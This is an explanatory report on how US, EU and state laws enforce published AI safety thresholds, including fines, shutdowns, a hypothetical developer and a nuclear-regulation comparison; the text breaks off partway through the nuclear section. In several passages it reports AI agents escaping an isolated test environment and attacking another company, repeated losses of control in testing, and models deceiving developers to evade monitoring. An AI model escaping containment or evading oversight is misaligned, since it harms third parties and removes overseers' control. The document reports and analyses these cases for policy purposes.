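# Enforcing published safety thresholds on AI developers: shutdown or graduated penalties

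## What a published safety threshold is and what counts as exceeding it

A published safety threshold is a limit on risk, capability or operation that a regulator or a company states publicly before anyone reaches it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits since at least the 1980s. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing their own limits in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, the document in which a developer states its thresholds and what it will do on reaching each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

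A developer that exceeds a safety threshold can hardly plead surprise, because the threshold was public. Broadly, the regulator can either impose a penalty that fits the size of the breach or order the developer to stop, though its powers vary a good deal by jurisdiction. Before choosing, it needs to know what counts as exceeding the threshold, which is less obvious for AI models than it sounds.

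### Risk, capability, compute and operating limits

A risk threshold states how probable and how severe a harm may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, says that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Where an industry uses two thresholds like this, operators whose risk falls between them typically have to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

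A capability threshold specifies what an AI model can do, as a proxy for risk. One such threshold, set by Claude's developer, Anthropic, rather than by a government, appears in version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

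A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. A developer whose model exceeds that figure must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it should be used to decide which models to examine more closely.

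An operating limit restricts how someone runs a system, whatever the current estimate of harm. In November 2026 Anthropic announced such a limit for itself. For fourteen days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable. The limit is a trial, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic will still let a model it has cleared for internal use do safety and security research during that period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislators to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, which a public authority could extend.

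The AI field's current distinction between risk and capability thresholds comes from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these thresholds refer directly to harm, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They therefore propose that a company first state how much risk is tolerable. It would then map the paths by which a model could lead to harm, find the capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerable level, and identify the safeguards that would bring it back down. The company would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the resulting capability threshold.

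Others took up the scheme quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, adopted much the same definitions in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also reports that capability thresholds had become the most common kind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define risk tiers by model capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates. The scheme's first step has been less widely adopted. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and gave much less attention to how likely that was. If no one has specified how much risk a capability threshold represents, a regulator cannot tell how much extra risk a developer took by ignoring it, and so has little basis for scaling a penalty to the danger.

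In the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they are within it. Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that AI relies mainly on developers governing themselves. Few specialists seem happy with that. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98. Leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42, while "thresholds should be enforceable" scored 1.46. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea and may have biased respondents towards thinking so, but that would not explain their dislike of thresholds set by companies alone.

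### Why reaching a capability threshold is usually allowed

Unlike a speed limit, most AI thresholds can be exceeded without a breach. Under Koessler and colleagues' definition, an activity may go ahead if the model is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safety measures are in place. A developer is in breach if it goes ahead above the threshold without those measures.

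OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys the model, along with security controls during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model. OpenAI can therefore keep a High model with no deployment safeguards in-house without breaching the framework, if the required security controls are in place. Releasing the same model without those safeguards would be a breach.

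It may help to write the two tests side by side. Let $R$ be the estimated risk and $R_{max}$ the published limit. An exceedance of a risk threshold is simply

$$R > R_{max}.$$

For a capability threshold, let $C$ be what the model can do, $C^{*}$ the threshold, $S$ the safeguards in place and $S^{*}$ the safeguards that the threshold requires for a given activity. An exceedance then needs

$$C \geq C^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad S < S^{*} \quad \text{while that activity goes on.}$$

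The inequality signs are a slight simplification, since neither capabilities nor safeguards fall on a single scale. To prove that a developer exceeded a threshold, a regulator has to establish all three conditions, which concern the model, the protections around it and what the developer was doing at the time.

Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability paired with its safeguards, and that others could take it to mean the capability alone. Exceeding the threshold is a violation in the first sense, but an ordinary event that calls for a response in the second. It is safer to say that a model *reaches* a threshold and to keep *exceedance* for being over an unconditional limit, or for continuing past a conditional one without the required safeguards.

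A few AI limits resemble the speed limit in that crossing them is itself a violation. Red lines are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the mitigations; some people who answered a public consultation alongside the expert survey proposed self-replication as one. The fourteen-day wait is another such limit, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses the phrase "speed limits" for rules of this type. Anthropic would exceed the limit if it put a new model to work on its successor on day thirteen, however good its safeguards were. Compute thresholds instead trigger duties. Under EU law, a developer that trains a model past $10^{25}$ operations breaks the law only if it neglects the duties that follow.

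### Four events that people confuse

News that a company has "crossed a safety threshold" can refer to any of four things.

Exceeding a threshold may mean that a model reached it. This is a finding about the model, usually from a test, and is not an offence under a conditional limit. A developer that finds and reports it has used the framework as intended.

"Exceeding a threshold" may mean that the developer failed to test. METR found commitments on when or how often to evaluate models in nine of the twelve frameworks. A company that skips an evaluation breaks such a commitment, but neither the company nor the regulator can tell from this whether the model reached the threshold.

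A developer exceeds a safety threshold in the strict sense when it goes ahead with development or deployment without the required safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies had set conditions for halting deployment in such a case, and eight had done so for halting development.

Last, the developer may have rewritten the threshold. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and there are legitimate reasons to make them, since people learn more about what models can do and which safeguards work. Rewriting a threshold doesn't change how dangerous the model is, but it can change whether the developer's conduct counts as a breach. This matters most where the law holds a company to its own text, as California's Senate Bill 53 does by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Koessler and colleagues favor fixing limits in advance partly because companies have a strong incentive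 to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Fixed limits still guard against this if the developer revises them while every model is far below them, but not if it revises them after an inconvenient test result.

### Graduated penalties and shutdowns

A graduated penalty is a sanction that grows with the size, duration or repetition of the exceedance. The simplest example is a daily fine that rises after the first week. A shutdown is an order or rule that stops an activity until the developer meets stated conditions, whereas an order that gives the developer no way to resume is a ban.

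Under a shutdown-only rule, every breach of the threshold, even a first or minor one, stops the activity, and no lesser penalty is available. If a regulator can fine a developer for a first breach and close its service for a third, the regime is graduated, with shutdown as its most severe penalty.

Expert opinion offers limited guidance on the choice. Most respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. The statement that capability thresholds should decide whether development pauses was among the most divisive, and about a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Respondents also differed on whether a company should tell an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold, with average agreement of 1.33 outside the private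 sector and 0.5 within it.

### What a shutdown can stop

An order could stop a training run, the developer's internal use of a model, a release, or a service that customers already rely on. Each kind of stop has happened recently, though in most cases the company made the decision itself.

Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. The fourteen-day wait applies to internal use, which is the easiest thing to overlook because a developer that halts a release can still run the model in-house, including to design its successor. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, one of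 the year's incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Of the four, only the last, stopping a live service, has an example of a government ordering it. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It left its other models running. The case shows how quickly a government can have a service switched off, but it is poor evidence about thresholds because the directive rested on export control and national security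 powers, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Orders tied to safety findings are so far mostly proposals. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's principles include giving authorities the power to block training, internal use and general release. A California state agency recommended emergency halt orders in November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the state does not yet have the power to issue them.

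All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. When a company sells access, it keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send requests to them, so it can end the service by refusing those requests. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copies, the company has no list of who holds them, and a holder can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft also puts copies outside the company's control, which is one reason why eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of weights. A shutdown can therefore contain an open model only if it happens before release. Private-sector respondents to the expert survey nonetheless tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42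 on average), while other respondents tended to favour them (0.52).

### One invented model, from missed test to rewritten limit

Harrow, an imaginary developer, has a framework with one capability threshold, which a model reaches when it can give a person with basic biology training substantial help in producing a known pathogen. Once a model reaches the threshold, Harrow must move the weights to a high-security cluster. Before any release, Harrow must also have a filter that blocks such requests and passes an outside test. The framework schedules a capability test for 2 March.

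Harrow is busy and skips the test at first. It runs the test on 4 May, finds that the model has reached the threshold, and moves the weights the same day. On 1 June it releases the model as a paid service, although the filter has failed the outside test. On 11 June it publishes a new framework in which help counts as "substantial" only if no rival model offers as much, and announces that its model is now below the threshold. The filter passes the outside test on 21 June.

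Suppose the regulator can charge \$200,000 for each day a test is late and \$2 million for each day of release without safeguards, rising to \$4 million after ten days. It can also order a stop.

| Event | Exceedance? | Graduated penalty that could apply | Shutdown that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: Harrow skips the test | Unknown | 63 days late, \$12.6 million | Training halts until Harrow runs the test |
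| 4 May: the model reaches the threshold | No, once the weights are secure | None | None |
| 1 June: Harrow releases without a working filter | Yes | \$20 million for the first ten days | Service stops until the filter passes |
| 11 June: Harrow rewrites the threshold | Not in itself | \$40 million for the next ten days, if the old text still binds | Service stays off until 21 June, if the old text still binds |

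The model may already have been over the threshold in March, when Harrow missed the test. If so, Harrow exceeded the threshold for two months while keeping dangerous weights under ordinary security. A test in May cannot show what the model could do in March, so no one will ever know whether it was over. Under a shutdown-only rule that covers only exceedances, Harrow would face no sanction for this period.

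Rewriting the threshold saves Harrow \$40 million under the fines, or ten days of revenue under the shutdown, but only if the law does not hold a developer to the text in force when it released the model. If the regulator had written the threshold, Harrow could not have changed it.

Suppose Harrow had published the weights on 1 June instead of selling access. The regulator could still fine the company, close its download page and halt its next training run, but the copies people downloaded in the first few hours would keep working without a filter.

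## What regulators can do when an AI developer exceeds a limit

Harrow's regulator could fine a developer for every day over the threshold and could also order it to stop. California and New York both have laws that hold a developer to its own published thresholds, but neither law provides for daily fines or a stop order. The most either state can get is a capped fine, and it has to go to court for that. The European Union can impose much larger fines and take a model off the European market. Most other powers to stop a model were still proposals in December 2026. The two most detailed proposals would apply only when a catastrophe looked imminent, which could be long after the developer had exceeded its threshold.

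### California and New York enforce the developer's own text

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

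The legislature defined the harm that a framework must address, which it called catastrophic risk, but set no capability threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer decides which capabilities would create such a risk and which safeguards would be enough.

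If the developer then breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to \$1 million per violation, depending on severity. The bill originally allowed \$10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final text leaves open whether a developer that offers a model for twenty days without the promised safeguards has committed one violation or twenty. If it counts as one, and Harrow is large enough for the law to cover it, Harrow would pay at most \$2 million for its late test and its release without a working filter, compared with up to \$72.6 million under the imaginary schedule of daily fines.

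SB 53 also does little to stop a developer from changing its threshold. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. On the most natural reading, Harrow would still be liable for breaches in the ten days before it redefined "substantial" help, because the old framework bound it then. The Attorney General would have a much weaker case for the ten days after. He might argue that Harrow's announcement was misleading, since the law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Harrow would reply that the announcement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defense under the same law.

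A larger weakness is that the law makes precise drafting risky. A developer can much more easily break a promise to halt deployment at a named test result than a promise to consider appropriate measures. The Attorney General could object that a very vague framework fails to describe the developer's approach, and publishing a non-compliant document is itself a violation. But winning that argument would not establish that any model was over a limit.

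SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a model. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation by their employer for reporting a danger or a violation. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, makes this gap one of its main criticisms in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians. The briefing notes that neither the Californian nor the New York law has a mechanism for halting a deployed model that is causing harm.

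The state may not hear about a dangerous event. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, agents running on the models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this requirement did not cover the attack, because the rule applies only to incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

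The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided that its conduct shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. So one could argue that OpenAI had to report, but this would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's own monitoring, not on what they did to Hugging Face.

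New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment that largely rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's closely. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same revenue test, and a developer again breaches it by failing to comply with its own framework. It is slightly stricter in places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

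New York's maximum penalty also rises from \$1 million for a first violation to \$3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General has to sue for any penalty. The clause is now *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

The New York legislature first passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act. That version let the Attorney General seek an injunction against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PauseAI UK. An amendment repealed that version before anyone could use this power, and the amended text provides only for civil penalties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from \$10 million and \$30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

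The amended act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. This requirement doesn't screen out dangerous models as a safety license could, because the statement need only identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. If a developer doesn't file, the office can fine it \$1,000 a day, or \$365,000 a year, after a hearing and without going to court. The office can also write further rules on reporting and publication, so the filing may come to require more information.

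### The European Union can fine a developer or withdraw its model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties, such as reducing systemic risk, on developers whose models pass its compute threshold. PauseAI UK points out that the act does not strictly require a safety framework. The Code of Practice proposes one as a way of meeting those duties. A developer that ignores its own capability threshold therefore doesn't automatically break EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would have to show that the developer had failed to meet the underlying duty, though breaching its framework would be good evidence of that.

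Article 101 then allows a fine of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The penalty is graduated because the Commission must take the breach's nature, gravity and duration into account. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing access to a model. It doesn't need a court's permission for any of this. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

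Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. Restricting or withdrawing a model limits its supply to new customers, while a recall also reaches those who already use it. Before it can demand mitigation, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article does not set this condition for a withdrawal, and it never requires that a catastrophe be imminent. The general principle of proportionality in EU law would still make it hard for the Commission to justify recalling a model over a single late test, for example.

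Formally, Article 93 only allows the Commission to "request" these measures. A developer that refuses and stays on the market faces a fine under Article 101, but no stronger penalty. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Some developers will presumably settle at this point, which would leave no public finding that they exceeded a limit.

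The Commission could not use these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so a company in San Francisco could still sell the same model to Americans or use it to train a successor.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can take action against an AI developer without relying on its AI statute. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and others like it. This was the first state lawsuit over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

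The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 covers abating, or ending, a public nuisance, which is one that affects a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarizes the state's nuisance argument as a claim that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users more than it benefits society.

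Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and tested them without their safeguards in an environment they could break out of. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. Meanwhile, Bonta alleges, the company was assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control. He also says OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

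The state wants injunctions, the return of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and \$2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total \$400,000. California courts have sometimes counted the people whom a company misled instead, which could produce a far larger sum for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

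The injunction probably matters more. Bonta said at his press conference that he wanted the court to direct OpenAI to make sure its testing and development are safe, Reuters reports. He did not ask the court to shut OpenAI down, but a judge who granted the injunction might shut down one activity by forbidding certain tests until the company could contain them.

Bonta's central charge concerns missing safeguards and misleading assurances, and it doesn't rest on a test result that put a model above a capability threshold. He hardly needs one, since he says OpenAI knew how capable its models were. In the notation used earlier, he more or less takes $C \geq C^{*}$ for granted and argues that $S < S^{*}$. He comes closest to alleging an exceedance where he claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.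 It could become important whether those policies include the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, because breaking that framework would itself be a violation.

Attorney General Bonta's choice of older statutes makes sense if he mainly wants to change what OpenAI does. SB 53 allows penalties up to 400 times as large per violation as the Unfair Competition Law does, but it does not provide for an injunction against the developer or the recovery of profits. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so he can still use them.

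OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs' failures would be a weak defense against a charge of misleading the public. They may matter more to the nuisance claim, where a court must decide what a reasonable developer would have done. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

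Four days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. They want much more, a court-ordered halt to further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

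The groups argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems, and that the companies know it. Their case doesn't depend on any company having exceeded its own threshold, so if a court accepted it, even a developer that fully complied with its framework would have to stop. As private plaintiffs under this law, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property, which the Attorney General does not have to do.

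### Proposals for daily fines and emergency stops

New York legislators have proposed a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would allow fines of up to \$1 million a day for a first violation of the RAISE Act and \$3 million a day for later ones, PYMNTS reports. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost \$90 million, against \$3 million under the present act. Harrow's twenty days without a working filter could cost \$20 million instead of \$1 million. The bill would also extend the act to any developer that had spent more than \$1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. It would require annual outside audits, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. These changes would make exceeding a limit more expensive and easier to detect, but they would not give the state the power to stop a model.

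In November 2026, the California report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommended letting the state order a developer to halt a model. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with emergency officials and a panel of outside experts. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but the model would stay off in the meantime.

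Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, so they could not close the whole service if blocking one function or one group of users were enough. They would also have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would therefore be a poor punishment, because a developer that fixed the fault overnight would be entitled to resume in the morning. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That fits the least-restrictive rule, since the state would not need to order anything if the company acted by itself.

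The report's other recommendations could do more to change how thresholds work in ordinary times. The panel proposes mandatory baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, so that developers would no longer be the only ones writing the rules they must follow. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings. The panel also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, since auditors who depend on a lab for work have reasons to please it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The panel also recommends letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI, which would be an operating limit in the sense used earlier.

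None of this is law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on what he calls "real shutdown authority".

The most specific federal proposal is a draft bill promoted by Anthropic, an AI developer. It would let the government block a model's release only if there were a danger of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of damage above \$1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would examine developers periodically and report any such danger to the department within 72 hours. To halt the release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Tom's Hardware describes the bill in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, drawing on reporting by Politico.

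Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as SB 53, but for a different purpose. In California, they define which risks a developer must plan for, and a developer can break its plan without bringing anyone close to harm. In the draft, they determine when the government may intervene, and the risk must be imminent as well as foreseeable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a model with a foreseeable risk of \$900 million in damage would not meet the threshold. A developer could ignore its own safety threshold, and even admit it, without giving Commerce grounds for an order.

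The draft would also make Commerce the only body able to seek such a stop. Anthropic would benefit, since it would face only one regulator, which would have to meet a high standard and persuade a judge. The arrangement is still defensible, because a shutdown can seriously harm a company and its customers, and a judge who hears the evidence first is some protection against a mistaken or political order. But it would delay a stop, because Commerce would have to leave the model running until the judge ruled, while California's officials could stop it first and defend the decision afterwards. If the clause that excludes other agencies also covers state officials, it would rule out California's emergency order altogether.

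Representative Ted Lieu's bill in Congress focuses on companies' internal procedures. Developers would report incidents to the government and set up a formal process for responding to them, ranging from a slowdown to a full shutdown, according to Mandiner, a Hungarian news outlet. Lieu has called it awkward that the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The process he proposes would at least make developers decide in advance how they would stop, though this is different from a regulator having the power to order them to.

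Other federal proposals are further from enforcing a threshold. Reuters mentions a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, which could help show that a developer had exceeded a limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to punish the development of superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. This ban would apply regardless of any safeguards a developer added.

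### Stopping a model before a catastrophe is imminent

| Law or proposal | What triggers it | Sanction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer breaks its own framework | Up to \$1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer breaks its own framework | Up to \$1 million, then up to \$3 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
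| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Developer breaches a duty in the act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission; courts can review |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission; courts can review |
| California unfair competition and nuisance law (in force) | Unlawful or misleading practice, or harm to the community | Injunction, loss of profits, \$2,500 per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
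| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | Violation of the RAISE Act | Up to \$1 million a day, then up to \$3 million a day | Presumably a court, as under the present act |
| California recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Emergency halt, by the least restrictive means | State officials; courts can review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage | Block on release | A federal judge, if Commerce applies |

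Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the clearest power to stop a model solely because its developer exceeded a limit. But to use it, the Commission would have to treat exceeding the limit as a breach of a duty or as a systemic risk, and it could act only on the European market.

California may have a similar power without having planned it. A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and courts can issue injunctions against unlawful business practices under the Unfair Competition Law. The Attorney General could therefore ask a judge to stop a release that violates the framework, even if no one has been hurt. The developer would answer that the legislature chose a capped fine for this breach and deliberately left out an injunction. Both arguments are plausible, and a court would have to decide.

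Under SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act, exceeding a limit is by itself grounds for only a fine. Anthropic's draft allows a model to be stopped only if a catastrophe is imminent, and California's recommendations require either that or a serious risk of losing control. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would be an exception among the proposals, because a developer would breach it just by starting too early.

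A test of imminence works better when officials can see a danger develop and may be able to act in time, as when agents escape from a test environment and begin attacking other companies. It is harder to apply to Harrow's model. For twenty days anyone could ask the model for help in producing a pathogen, and the filter that should have refused did not work reliably. A regulator could prove this and still be unable to name a person who was planning an attack, so a judge might well find that no catastrophe was imminent. By the time there was evidence of a plot, the plotter would already have had the model's help.

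## Stopping to restore safety and stopping to punish: nuclear power

Most American proposals for stopping an AI model would allow a shutdown only once a catastrophe was imminent. Under US nuclear regulation, reactors shut down much earlier, often while nobody is in any danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, doesn't first have to show that the operator did anything wrong. Usually the operator shuts the reactor down itself because its license requires it to.

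A shutdown of this kind is protective. It begins when a plant loses some of its margin of safety and ends when the plant regains it. A punitive shutdown penalizes an operator for its conduct, so it could continue after the plant was safe again. The two are easiest to tell apart by what the operator must do before restarting. If fixing the problem is enough, the shutdown is protective.

A shutdown is expensive whether it is meant to restore safety or to punish. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth \$960,000 at an illustrative price of \$40 each. The NRC can fine an operator at most \$372,240 a day for one violation. A shutdown meant only to restore safety can therefore cost an operator more than two and a half times the maximum fine.

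### The limits in a reactor's license

Every US power reactor has technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its license. Under 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), a company applying for a license proposes its own specifications based on its safety analysis, and the NRC may add more. In one NRC example, an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch leads to a limit at that same pressure. Once approved, the specifications become part of the license, and the operator generally can't change them without a license amendment.

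The strictest limits, called safety limits, apply to measurements such as pressure and temperature and protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. The rule reads, "If any safety limit is exceeded, the reactor must be shut down." The operator must also notify the NRC, find the cause and record what it will do to prevent a repeat. It can't restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. These requirements apply however small or brief the excess.

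Such a severe rule is workable partly because operators should almost never trigger it. Where a measurement has a safety limit, the automatic protection must correct the problem before the reactor reaches that limit. In one common design of boiling-water reactor, for example, the operator has to keep the pressure below about 1,020 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts itself down at about 1,050, far below the safety limit of 1,325. An operator that discovers the automatic system isn't working properly must take appropriate action, which may mean shutting down the reactor even though the pressure is normal.

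Limiting conditions for operation cover more ordinary problems and state the minimum equipment and performance that a plant needs to run safely. An operator that no longer meets one must either shut down or follow whatever remedy the specifications allow, typically a repair within a set time. In a letter to reactor operators, the NRC explained that these conditions generally require all the redundant parts of a safety system to work. If one part fails, the plant can usually still cope with an accident but no longer has a backup.

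An operator that meets the deadline hasn't broken its license, even though its safety equipment was below the required level for a while. It would be in breach if it kept operating past the deadline. This rule resembles a conditional capability threshold for AI, but it also sets a deadline for restoring a failed safeguard, which most AI frameworks lack.

The same regulation treats fuel reprocessing plants more flexibly. An operator that exceeds a safety limit there may be able to take corrective action or close only the affected part of the process. It doesn't have to shut down at all if stopping would reduce the margin of safety further.

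### A failed generator, hour by hour

A nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its fuel even after the reactor has stopped. This normally comes from the grid, with emergency diesel generators as backup. The traditional text of the NRC's template specifications for Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors requires two working generators. Individual plants have modified the details, and some may now extend repair times after calculating the risk.

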